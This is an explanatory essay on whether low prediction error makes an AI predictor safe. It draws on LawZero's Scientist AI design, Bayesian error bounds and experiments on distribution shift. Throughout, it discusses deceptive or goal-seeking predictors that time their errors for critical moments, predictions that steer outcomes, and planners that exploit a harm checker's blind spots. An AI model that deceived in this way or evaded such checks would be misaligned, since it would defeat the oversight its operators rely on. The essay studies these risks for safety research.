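# Is low prediction error enough to make an AI predictor safe?

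## How a predictor weighs hypotheses, and what is in dispute

An AI predictor takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. Weather models have done this for rain and wind for decades. The predictors discussed here would take any question that has a definite answer and can be written in ordinary language. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, introduces one such design in *The Case for Scientist AI*. In its example, the input is the sentence "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and the output is 0.05.

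Some AI safety researchers would like to build very capable predictors instead of very capable agents. An agent chooses actions to bring about the outcomes it prefers, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that a powerful agent prefers the right ones. A system that only reports probabilities looks easier to trust. Its errors are also measurable, because a fixed formula can calculate a penalty from each forecast and its outcome. For some predictors, mathematicians can prove, under stated assumptions, that the total penalty stays below a known limit, called an error bound. It is still disputed whether such a proof would justify relying on the predictor where a wrong answer could kill people.

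### Predicting an agent and being one

A good general predictor needs a lot of knowledge about agents, because people, firms and other AI systems cause much of what anyone would want to forecast. Having that knowledge does not make it an agent. For example, a predictor following a chess game might give a probability of 0.7 that White will sacrifice the bishop. It may need a detailed model of White's plans, including traps, to arrive at that number, but the number would be the same whether the sacrifice wins or loses the game for the side the predictor's owner supports. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that this is true of science in general, since a researcher can model goal-seeking creatures without needing any goals to do the modelling.

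*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) splits agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and treats each as a matter of degree. A chess engine is goal-directed because it has a preference for winning over losing, whereas a classifier that learns only to match its data is not. If the classifier's designers make one class count double, it acquires a small preference, because something other than the evidence now influences its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of an "honest" predictor on the same idea. Such a predictor's outputs can be wrong, but they depend only on its starting assumptions and its data, not on how desirable the effects of an answer would be.

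Using a predictor can easily turn it into an agent. If someone draws a move at random from the chess predictor's forecast and makes it on the board, the same probabilities are now being used to play chess. Fornasiere and colleagues note that this happens with language models. A model of human text has no goals in itself, but sampling text from it often produces agent-like behaviour because the humans who wrote the training text were agents.

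### Four hypotheses about a dam

The predictors in this debate work, at least in the ideal, by weighing hypotheses. A hypothesis is a candidate account of how the data arise, and it assigns a probability to each possible observation. The weights on the hypotheses before any data are called the prior, and the weights after the data are called the posterior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then dividing by the sum of these products so that the weights add up to 1. The predictor's forecast is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their current weights.

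Suppose a predictor forecasts every morning whether a dam will hold through the day, and considers four hypotheses:

- *Chance*, with prior weight 0.4, always gives 0.5.
- *World*, with 0.3, tracks the physical state of the dam.
- *Report*, with 0.2, tracks what the engineers' log will say about the dam.
- *Defector*, with 0.1, gives the same probabilities as *world* until a flood day comes.

On an ordinary day the dam holds and the log records that it held. Under *world*, *report* and *defector*, this has a probability of 0.9; under *chance*, it has a probability of 0.5. For the first day, multiplying each hypothesis's starting weight by this probability gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for *chance*, and 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09 for the other three. The products sum to 0.74, which is also the probability the predictor gave that morning that the dam would hold. Dividing each product by this sum gives the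 second row below, and repeating the calculation gives the rest.

| Ordinary days so far | *chance* | *world* | *report* | *defector* | Next ordinary day's forecast that the dam holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.740 |
| 1 | 0.270 | 0.365 | 0.243 | 0.122 | 0.792 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.483 | 0.322 | 0.161 | 0.886 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.499 | 0.333 | 0.166 | 0.899 |
| 20 | 0.000005 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.900 |

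Bayesian updating quickly removes most of the weight from *chance*, as it should. The other three hypotheses gain only the weight that *chance* loses, and they end in the same 3 : 2 : 1 proportions they began in.

The dam predictor is now good by the usual standards. The standard penalty is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a forecast of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a forecast of 0.1 gives 2.30. The dam predictor's loss fell from 0.30 on the first day to 0.11 by the twentieth. A predictor can also be tested for calibration, which means that events it gives a probability of 0.9 happen nine times in ten, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is weaker than accuracy. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't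 help anyone tell which days will be wet. Twenty successes in a row at around 0.9 are, if anything, slightly more than we would expect from a calibrated predictor. A forecaster whose 0.9 was exactly right would have such a run about one time in eight.

On the twenty-first day there is a flood. *World* takes the rising water into account and gives failure 0.9. *Report* gives failure 0.1, perhaps because the engineers fill in the log early in the morning and will write "holding" whatever happens later. *Defector* also gives 0.1, because this is the day on which it departs from *world*. The predictor's probability of failure is therefore

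0.5 × 0.9 + 0.333 × 0.1 + 0.167 × 0.1 = 0.50.

The predictor has made no errors before the one day when the answer matters. On that day it does no better than a coin toss, even though it gives half its weight to a hypothesis that predicts the correct answer.

Given these priors and these twenty days, 0.5 is the correct posterior probability. The problem is that an ordinary day multiplies the weights of *world*, *report* and *defector* by the same 0.9, so the ratios between them would stay the same even after twenty thousand ordinary days. If hypotheses have assigned the same probabilities to all the data, their relative weights depend only on the prior.

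The flood-day forecast depends on the prior. If most of the weight on *world* moves to *report*, the priors become 0.4, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1. The three hypotheses that agree still share 0.6, so the predictor makes the same forecasts on all twenty ordinary days and has the same log loss. On the flood day, however, it gives failure a probability of 0.14. An operator who evacuates the valley at 0.2 would act on the first predictor's forecast but not the second's, and could not have used their records to tell the two predictors apart.

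If the dam fails and the first predictor receives the failure as data, its weight on *world* jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 in a single step, a larger change than over the previous twenty days combined. But this update comes a day too late to predict the failure. Adding past floods to the training data solves the problem for floods, but not for other conditions that the data do not cover, such as an earthquake. Such a gap between the conditions of training and those of use is called distribution shift.

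A real system would have far more than four hypotheses. For Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, the hypotheses are causal models, in effect programs that compute each fact about the world from other facts and random noise. Their prior gives every such program some weight, and they suggest giving more to shorter ones. Such a prior would probably give *defector* less weight, because the clause "until a flood day" makes its program longer. It is much less clear that the prior would give *report* less weight. No machine could evaluate all these programs one by one, so a neural network has to learn to estimate the posterior directly, which adds its own errors.

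If two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system described by Fornasiere and colleagues averages over both and does not search for an experiment that would decide between them. They count this as a merit, and it is sensible for a machine that should not interfere with the world. But as the dam example shows, someone else then has to notice that the tie exists and that it matters.

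### What the two sides claim

Most of the recent argument is about Scientist AI, a plan from LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to pursue it. Its core is a neural network that approximates a Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language, the quantity in the last row of the dam table but on an enormous scale. Each record in the training data is marked as either an observed fact or something a named source said. The network trains on a fixed dataset, and no training signal rewards it for the effects of its released answers. A guardrail withholds an answer when the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of some specified harm too far. Any goal-seeking a task requires goes into separate code that people can audit. The 2026 paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues adds a theorem meant to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous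 predictor. Scientist AI is still a design. For the step that sorts the training data, for example, the paper states requirements but gives no finished algorithm.

One side of the dispute holds that a sufficiently accurate predictor is safe because it cannot also be deceptive. To mislead anyone, a predictor has to return a probability other than the one its evidence supports, and log loss penalizes the difference. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.9 probability of failure. A predictor that returns 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.33. Returning a falsely reassuring 0.1 raises the expected penalty to 2.08, and even a modest exaggeration to 0.99 raises it to 0.47. The truthful probability always has the lowest expected penalty, so a proof that the total penalty is small would also prove that large lies are few. The same reasoning applies when a guardrail needs to know whether releasing a given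 answer would cause harm. On this view, a predictor's hidden aims would necessarily show up in its error record.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Michael Cohen, 2021) takes this approach for an imitation learner, a system that predicts what a human demonstrator would do and then does it. The learner asks the human for help when plausible hypotheses disagree about the probabilities. As long as the prior gives some weight to the correct model of the human, an event that would have been unlikely with the human in charge then has a provable upper limit on its probability with the imitator in charge. The underlying idea, as a commenter on the post put it, is that better learning algorithms eliminate errors, including deliberately misleading ones. Asking for help when hypotheses disagree would also have caught the flood day, when *world* gave failure a probability of 0.9 and its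 rivals gave it 0.1. But an imitator can always ask the human, whose behaviour is by definition the right answer, whereas at the dam there may be nobody who knows the answer.

Bengio's conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) makes a more guarded argument from accuracy. (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting a model to report its own knowledge rather than what a person would say.) Bengio treats the predictor as sorting statements into true, false and unknown. He argues that, with enough data and computation, its confident "true" and "false" answers will be right, and its worst failure will be to answer "unknown" when it has the knowledge to decide. Because future harm is uncertain, he has the predictor judge a statement about its probability, which is definitely true or false, such as "the probability of this harm lies between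 0.9 and 0.95". A cautious operator can then refuse every action whose probability of harm the predictor does not confidently place below the danger threshold. Bengio concedes that this leaves ELK unsolved but calls it sufficient for safety. He also requires more of training than accuracy. The system must not learn from the errors its predictions make out in the world, or from errors it anticipates making there, since either would reward it for changing the world to fit its forecasts.

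The other side accepts the arithmetic of log loss but argues that safety requires three further conditions. First, the hypotheses must describe reality, including in new cases. The hypothesis *report* fails this condition on the flood day, even though it has no harmful goal. Second, the predictions must not steer the events they predict. Third, neither the hypotheses nor the trained network may have goals of their own. *Defector* is an example of a hypothesis with such a goal, but a network could in principle acquire a goal that appears in none of the hypotheses.

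Much of the disagreement is about which questions "accurate" covers. If it means accurate on every question anyone will ever ask, including those about floods, then *report* and *defector* are no longer a threat, because a predictor that put much weight on them would not be accurate. However, nobody can measure that kind of accuracy in advance, and the dam predictor's record did not establish it. The condition about steering would still be needed even if the predictor were perfectly accurate. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to forecast the result. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the match. Because his forecast is correct, a record of his errors would not reveal that he threw it.

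Hardly anyone who has worked on the problem in detail argues that accuracy alone makes a predictor safe. LawZero says that a predictor may be accurate and still have hidden goals, so its design also restricts the training signal. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Steven Byrnes (2021) looked for an argument that a world model trained purely on prediction error will do nothing dangerous. He ended up slightly optimistic but without a proof. One reply to him was that training might produce a deceptive system because deception is a simple way to score well, even if nothing in training specifically rewards it. People still disagree about how much accuracy contributes to safety and how hard it is to secure whatever else safety requires.

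In their safety theorem, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues measure danger relative to the posterior, not the truth, and they explicitly leave open whether a finite dataset contains enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. On the morning of the flood, the posterior probability of failure is 0.5, or 0.14 under the altered prior. A network that reproduced either number exactly would have fully met its training target.

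## What a bound on prediction error guarantees

A Bayesian posterior can be wrong about the world, but a theorem limits the total error of its forecasts. If one of the predictor's hypotheses is correct, the expected total gap between its forecasts and the true probabilities is finite, even over infinitely many forecasts. The limit depends only on the prior weight of the correct hypothesis.

### Deriving the bound

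Suppose a predictor forecasts a sequence of outcomes one at a time, and one of its hypotheses, with prior weight w, gives the true probability of each outcome. Write μ for the probability that this true hypothesis gives to everything that has happened up to some day. Write ξ for the probability that the predictor gave to the same events, which is the product of its daily forecasts. Bayes' rule makes ξ equal to the average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses give to the whole sequence, weighted by their priors. No term in that average can be negative, and one of the terms is w × μ, so

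ξ ≥ w × μ, and therefore ln(μ/ξ) ≤ ln(1/w).

The quantity ln(μ/ξ) is the predictor's total log loss minus the total log loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. This excess is at most ln(1/w) for every sequence, however long.

A limit on excess log loss also limits how far the forecasts can be from the true probabilities. If the true probabilities on some day are p and the forecasts are q, the expected excess loss that day is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the possible outcomes. Statisticians call this sum the relative entropy, or divergence. It is zero when the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise. Added up over all the days, the expected divergence is at most ln(1/w). Marcus Hutter derives this bound in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* and converts it to squared error. For a yes-or-no question, the squared gap between the true probability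 and the forecast is at most half the divergence. A limit on the total squared gap also limits how many forecasts can be far off.

| Prior weight of the true hypothesis | Total divergence, in nats (units of log loss) | Total squared error | Forecasts off by more than 0.1 | Forecasts off by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) | 13.9 | 6.9 | 693 | 28 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 693 | 347 | 34,657 | 1,386 |

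Each entry is an upper limit on an expected total over all time. A predictor that initially gives the truth a one-in-a-million chance will make at most 28 forecasts that are off by more than 0.5 on average, even if it answers questions forever.

The bound holds on average, and the divergence in a single run can be much larger. Take a fair coin, and a predictor that gives half its weight to "fair" and half to "always heads". Its expected total divergence is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But one run in 1,024 begins with ten heads. After such a run, the predictor gives tails a probability of 0.0005, and its divergence totals 16 nats. Its log loss over those ten tosses is only 0.69 nats, whereas a forecaster who knew that the coin was fair would have lost 6.93. The predictor therefore has the lower loss even though it is badly wrong about the next toss. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete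 Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) proves limits that hold with high probability instead of on average. It also shows that in an unlucky history of probability δ, the total divergence can grow roughly as the square of ln(1/δ).

### Three related guarantees

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of machine induction, made the bound more useful by including every hypothesis that a computer program can express, so nobody has to guess the true one in advance. Each hypothesis gets a prior weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program. The limit is then K × ln 2 nats, or about 0.69 nats for each bit of the true hypothesis's shortest program. For a sequence that a program generates without randomness, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that the probabilities the predictor assigns to wrong next symbols add up to at most K × ln 2. The predictor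 has a log loss of more than ln 2 whenever it gives the actual next symbol a probability below one half, so this can happen at most K times. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* also covers random sequences, and shows that Solomonoff's predictor makes finitely many errors if a forecaster who knew the true distribution would.

Solomonoff's version assumes only that a program could compute the true probabilities. However, no computer can calculate his forecasts exactly, and the limit may be very large. If the shortest correct description of the relevant part of the world takes one megabyte, K is eight million bits and the limit is about 5.5 million nats.

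In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about forecasts of the distant future, including events such as "this reactor will never melt down". The theorem assumes that the forecaster gives zero probability only to events whose true probability is zero, a condition called absolute continuity. As data accumulate, the largest gap between the forecaster's probabilities and the true ones, across all events, then shrinks to zero with probability 1. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, notes that a mixture ξ that includes the true distribution μ with weight w > 0 always meets this condition, because ξ ≥ w × μ. The argument does not require the data to be independent or the world to be stable.

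The theorem does not give a rate of convergence, though. In Hutter's example, there are two hypotheses, that the sequence is all ones or that it is n ones followed by zeros forever. If the second is true, the first n observations still fit both, and n can be arbitrarily large. For forecasts a fixed number of steps ahead, the total error is bounded, but the bound grows in proportion to that number.

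*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) notes that the theorem, in its original Bayesian reading, is about one forecaster's certainty that the other will come to agree with her. It guarantees something about the world only if her probabilities are the true ones.

Machine learning often relies on a guarantee for independent examples from a single source. Suppose a hypothesis gives wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of the cases from that source. The chance that it gets m independent examples all right is then below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). With N hypotheses to choose from, the chance that any hypothesis this bad has a perfect record is at most N times as large. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis with a perfect record has an error rate of at most

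(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For 2²⁰ hypotheses and δ = 0.001, about 20,800 examples without a mistake are enough to certify an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000. No hypothesis has to be true everywhere, but future questions must come from the same source as the examples, so the guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift.

### If no hypothesis is correct

The mixture bound and Solomonoff's version both assume realisability, meaning that a correct hypothesis is among those the predictor considers. Blackwell and Dubins's condition is slightly weaker, but *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that forecasts essentially cannot merge without that condition.

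Without realisability, a weaker inequality holds. For any hypothesis in the mixture, the predictor's expected total divergence is at most ln(1/prior weight of that hypothesis) plus that hypothesis's own total divergence from the truth. The extra term keeps growing if the hypothesis keeps making errors. When the data are independent draws, the posterior weight moves to whichever hypotheses have the smallest divergence from the truth (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*).

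The hypothesis that is most accurate on average may be the wrong one to trust in an emergency. Suppose the true probability of a power cut is 0.10 on ordinary days and 0.90 during a solar storm, and that a storm comes on one day in 10,000. Hypothesis A gives 0.10 every day, so it is wrong only during storms. Hypothesis B is exactly right about storms but gives 0.11 on ordinary days. The average daily divergence from the true probabilities is 0.00018 nats for A and 0.00052 for B, so a Bayesian predictor with only these two hypotheses will end up relying on A. It will then incur a further divergence of 1.76 nats at every storm.

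Bengio and colleagues make realisability a formal requirement in their 2026 safety paper. They defend it on the grounds that their hypotheses can be programs of any length, which should be able to express every known scientific model. This is a good defence in the ideal case, and adding hypotheses raises the limit only slightly, by 0.69 nats each time the number of equally weighted hypotheses doubles. The defence is less convincing for a real network, which may never represent the correct program.

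### The case that a small error total is enough

If realisability holds, the argument for relying on accuracy is strong. Suppose each hypothesis makes definite predictions and the predictor follows the weighted majority. Each time the predictor is wrong, hypotheses with at least half of the remaining weight are also wrong and are eliminated. A deceptive hypothesis is eliminated like any other when it predicts wrongly. The true hypothesis is never eliminated, so if it began with weight 2⁻²⁰, the predictor can make at most 20 mistakes, as Hutter explains.

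This guarantee also limits the losses from decisions based on the forecasts. Suppose each decision leads to a loss between 0 and 1, and someone who knew the true probabilities could avoid all losses. Hutter proves that a decision-maker who relies on the mixture then loses at most 2 × ln(1/w) in total. For w = 2⁻²⁰, that is 27.7, regardless of the number of decisions.

The predictor can also forecast harms. Its probability for a harm is an average over hypotheses, so it is at least the posterior weight of the true hypothesis times the true probability of the harm. If the true hypothesis has half the weight, the predictor understates the probability of any harm by at most a factor of two. Unlike the limits on totals, this bound holds for each question separately. Bengio and colleagues also prove in the 2024 paper that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis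 never falls below δ × w. In that case, the predictor's probability for a harm is at least δ × w times the true probability on every question it will ever face. If the data are independent draws and no two hypotheses are identical, the weight of the true hypothesis tends to 1.

Nobody knows the current weight of the truth, so an operator can rely only on the guaranteed minimum. With w = 2⁻²⁰ and δ = 0.01, the operator has to divide the forecast by about 10⁻⁸. To be sure that a risk is below 1 in 1,000, the operator would need a forecast below about 1 in 100 billion.

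The 2024 paper offers a tighter method, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and blocks an action if the probability of harm is too high under any of them. Hypotheses are ranked from most to least probable, and each one stays in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is below δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set always contains the true hypothesis.

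Bengio and colleagues tested this in a small simulated game. An agent has ten actions with partly unknown rewards, and any reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At high α it also usually underestimated the harm from actions whose true chance of an explosion was one half. A guardrail that used the predictor's average forecast prevented all explosions when its threshold was strict, but allowed many when it was looser. So the guarantee for single questions holds, but in practice it may require blocking most of what people want to do. Bengio and colleagues list reducing this overcaution as an open problem.

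### What the total leaves open

A limit on total error does not determine when the errors happen. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* shows that, after some data have come in, the expected divergence still to come is at most ln(1/posterior weight of the truth). Data on which the remaining hypotheses agree do not lower this limit. At the dam, twenty ordinary days had lowered it from 1.20 to 0.69 nats. Further ordinary days would have left it at 0.69, and the flood-day forecast accounted for only 0.37 of that.

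A bound on total error also does not determine which questions the predictor gets wrong. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 over a million questions permits 1,000 errors, which could fall on any of the questions. Suppose 1,000 of the questions are about whether to shut down a chemical plant. If errors fall at random, we would expect about one wrong answer among them. But the same error rate is compatible with getting all 1,000 wrong and the other 999,000 right. This is extremely unlikely to happen by chance, but a hypothesis that times its errors could cause it. So could ignorance, if questions about shutdowns are rare and unlike the rest.

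The accuracy argument for Scientist AI has the same gap. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues show that if the network converges to the posterior on the questions it is asked in use, confident answers that the posterior does not support become vanishingly rare with enough computation. They call this guarantee "distributional". After any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some unusual questions, and they suggest extra caution where safety is critical.

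Finally, divergence measures the distance between probabilities, not the harm a mistake causes, so a guarantee about decisions has to include losses separately. Hutter discusses a bound by Neri Merhav and Meir Feder on the extra loss from acting on the mixture instead of the true probabilities. Over n decisions, the extra loss is at most √(2n × ln(1/w)) times the largest loss that a single decision can cause. For a million decisions and w = 2⁻²⁰, this comes to about 5,300 times the largest loss, or 0.5% of it per decision. That is an excellent guarantee when the largest loss is minor, but if one decision could destroy a city, the bound would allow a loss equivalent to about 5,300 destroyed cities. The setting also assumes that actions do not influence what happens next, which is false of an action that destroys a city.

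### When average error is enough

A low average error is enough for some uses. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before it does much damage. For a situation to be low-stakes, AI systems must also be unable to quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

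Christiano makes the argument precise by comparing a system with an aligned one, which does what its users would want. For each possible output, he considers the expected value of the future if the system gives that output now and behaves in an aligned way from then on. Let ρ be the largest difference that a single output can make to this value, k the number of decisions between collecting data and using a model trained on it, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system to lose at most a constant times ρ × k × √T in value compared with the aligned system.

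Over a million decisions, each with a worst possible cost of $10, the total shortfall is at most $10,000, or one cent per decision, if retraining is immediate (k = 1) and the constant is 1. With a delay of 100 decisions, it is at most $1 million, or one dollar per decision. The average shortfall shrinks towards zero as T grows, because √T grows more slowly than T.

The proof adds up the value lost at each step and applies a standard result about online learning, in which a system keeps learning while it is in use. That result holds for convex losses, where training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so Christiano relies on heuristic arguments that they will behave similarly. He also assumes that someone can supply a good measure of value to train on. Even if these assumptions hold, he warns that a low-stakes situation could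 deteriorate in thousands of tiny steps, none of which people understand.

When an error is irreversible, the premise that ρ is small fails. Christiano's measure assumes perfect behaviour after the mistake, so it already accounts for any repair that later good decisions could make. If they can repair nothing, a single output can destroy everything at stake. The sum over steps is still valid, but the bound of ρ × k × √T then exceeds the total value that could be lost, so it guarantees nothing. Retraining does not help, because it improves only the decisions made after the loss.

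Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable, and so only require the average loss to approach zero. For permanent catastrophes, they instead target the probability of avoiding catastrophe at every step, which is the product of the probabilities of avoiding it at each step. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 at each step, the chance of getting through a million steps is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Keeping the total risk over those steps below 1% would require an average risk of about 1 in 100 million per step. Even knowing the true probabilities does not help if the threshold for acting allows too much risk. In the explosion game, Bengio and colleagues calculate that taking a 10% risk at each of 25 steps leads to an explosion 93% of the time.

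Plaut and colleagues therefore require the system's total extra risk, compared with a human mentor's, to approach zero as the number of steps grows. They prove that a system that asks the mentor for help less and less often cannot meet this requirement in general, even if the mentor would always avoid catastrophe. It can if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known, learnable class and an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in similar situations. The basic rule, described in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), is that the system acts on its own when a situation is close to relevant ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help.

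## Whether accuracy carries over to new questions

A predictor's average error depends on the questions it is asked. Suppose the dam predictor is exactly right on ordinary days but understates the probability of failure by 0.4 on flood days. If floods come on one day in 10,000, its average error is 0.00004. If the climate changes and floods come on one day in 100, its average error rises to 0.004. If the emergency services consult it only during floods, its average error is 0.4.

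The error grows in proportion to how much more often floods come up. In general, if no question is more than C times as frequent in use as it was in testing, the average error in use is at most C times the tested average. Without further information, the tested average can't guarantee a tighter limit. For conditions that never came up in testing, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

Distribution shift can also change the correct answer to a familiar question. If engineers raise the dam wall by five metres, the water level that used to mean danger no longer does. A predictor that had learned how water pressure acts on a wall could account for this, but one that had only learned the old danger level could not, even though both would have had the same record before then.

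### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this difference in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in solar systems it had not seen. It could also continue orbits accurately for long stretches.

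Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had learned this law while predicting orbits should need only a few examples to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict orbits and trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, but its force predictions were still poor. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and ran a symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force depend on a single mass and not on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that had access to the true masses,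 positions and velocities.

The researchers also used a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. They made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of a solar system's physical state, and trained the network further on each one. If the network had organised its knowledge around physical states, it would have given similar answers for similar states. But it often gave different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones.

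Networks trained on the board game Othello had a related weakness. Their top prediction for the next move was legal about 90% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained them further to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. They had often learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict legal moves.

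The solar systems used to test the orbit predictions came from the same simulation as the training data. The guarantee for independent examples from a single source therefore applied, and the predictions were accurate. The network made errors when the question was what force was acting on a planet rather than where the planet would go. However, one network's failure doesn't show that accurate predictors in general fail to learn the underlying law.

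Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that design choices caused the failure. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions, and it did so imperfectly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. With only the last two positions, the network computed forces internally, and a linear readout recovered them almost perfectly (R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect). With 100 positions, the readout recovered forces less well (about 0.9), but it recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly. The network was fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing the curve, much as Kepler did before Newton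 explained why orbits are ellipses.

The ellipse-fitting network had the lower prediction error, because a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. Choosing between the networks by prediction error would therefore favour the one that had learned the force law less well. If a collision then knocked the planet into a new orbit, a model that computes forces could continue from two positions after the collision, but an ellipse fitted to the earlier positions would still describe the old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that only models that learn the mechanism will generalise this far, and they call prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for understanding. Their remedy was easier to find because physicists already know that predicting with Newton's law requires only the last two positions, and it is harder to choose the right restriction for a law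 that nobody has discovered yet.

### How the Scientist AI argument handles new questions

Bengio and colleagues address the two kinds of shift separately in their 2026 paper. To deal with changing answers, they require every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event. A mechanism is the part of a causal model that computes one variable. Whether the dam fails in 2030 must therefore depend on water pressure and wall strength in the same way as some past failure did, even if the pressure and strength have new values. Any data about that mechanism then also constrain the forecast. They justify the requirement on the grounds that causal laws don't change over time, so physics will be the same in 2030 as it is now.

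This is a reasonable assumption about the world, but it does not rule out hypotheses such as *defector*, which applies one unchanging rule that treats floods differently. A network can also fail to learn a mechanism that is the same everywhere, as in the orbit experiment, where a single law of gravity governed all of the simulated planets.

The other kind of shift is a change in how often each question comes up. Most machine learning systems train on questions with known answers and then have to generalise to questions without them. Scientist AI instead trains towards the posterior probability, which the prior and the dataset determine for every question, including questions about the future. Training can therefore, in principle, cover any question without waiting for the outcome. Bengio and colleagues also require training to give a minimum share of its weight to the harm questions that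 the guardrail will use. They conclude that generalisation becomes an optimisation problem, because more computation brings the network closer to its target without more data.

However, this only helps if the optimisation succeeds, which the paper assumes. Its Assumption 4.13 states that the network's answers converge to the posterior on the questions that the predictor will get in use. More exactly, the probability of getting a question on which the network misses the posterior by more than a certain tolerance goes to zero as training continues, and the tolerance also shrinks to zero.

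Bengio and colleagues do not prove that accuracy carries over to new questions. They require a training objective whose only minimum is the posterior, so a network that reached the minimum would be exactly right on every question. But a real training run stops short of the minimum, and the requirement does not determine which questions the remaining errors affect. The paper leaves the relation between computation and error to future work.

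Given the assumption, the paper's result about confident errors (Proposition 4.14) follows in one step. For example, a confident error could be an answer above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10. In either case, the network misses the posterior by more than 0.05. Once the tolerance has shrunk below 0.05, the assumption implies that misses this large become vanishingly rare, so confident errors do too. The paper calls this property epistemic caution. The same argument works for stricter or looser definitions of confidence. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the network will generalise rather than giving evidence that it will.

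The assumption also requires the questions to come from a distribution that stays fixed as the network trains. That is plausible if people ask about whatever they need to know, but much less plausible if a program consults the predictor to choose the questions, because each new version would then get different questions.

### Questions chosen by a search

Suppose a company's planning software considers 10,000 possible actions and uses a predictor to check each one for harm. The predictor is right about 9,990 of them. The other ten are harmful, but they pass the check because the predictor underestimates the harm. Its error rate is 0.1%, and software that chose an action at random would pick one of the ten only once in 1,000 times. But this software picks the most profitable action that passes. If the ten are the most profitable because they skip safety measures, it will pick one of them every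 time.

This is an extreme distribution shift. An action that made up one ten-thousandth of the test questions now makes up all the decisions, so C is 10,000. If profit were unrelated to the predictor's errors, the search would pick one of the ten about as rarely as a random choice would. But there is reason to expect a connection if cutting corners is profitable, because many of the most profitable actions will then be harmful, and the check removes all of these except the ones whose harm it underestimates.

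The danger also depends on how many actions the search examines. The table is based on the assumptions that the search draws candidates at random from the 10,000 actions, with repeats allowed, and that any of the ten harmful actions would beat every harmless one.

| Candidates examined | Chance that the search picks an action whose harm the predictor underestimates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
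| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

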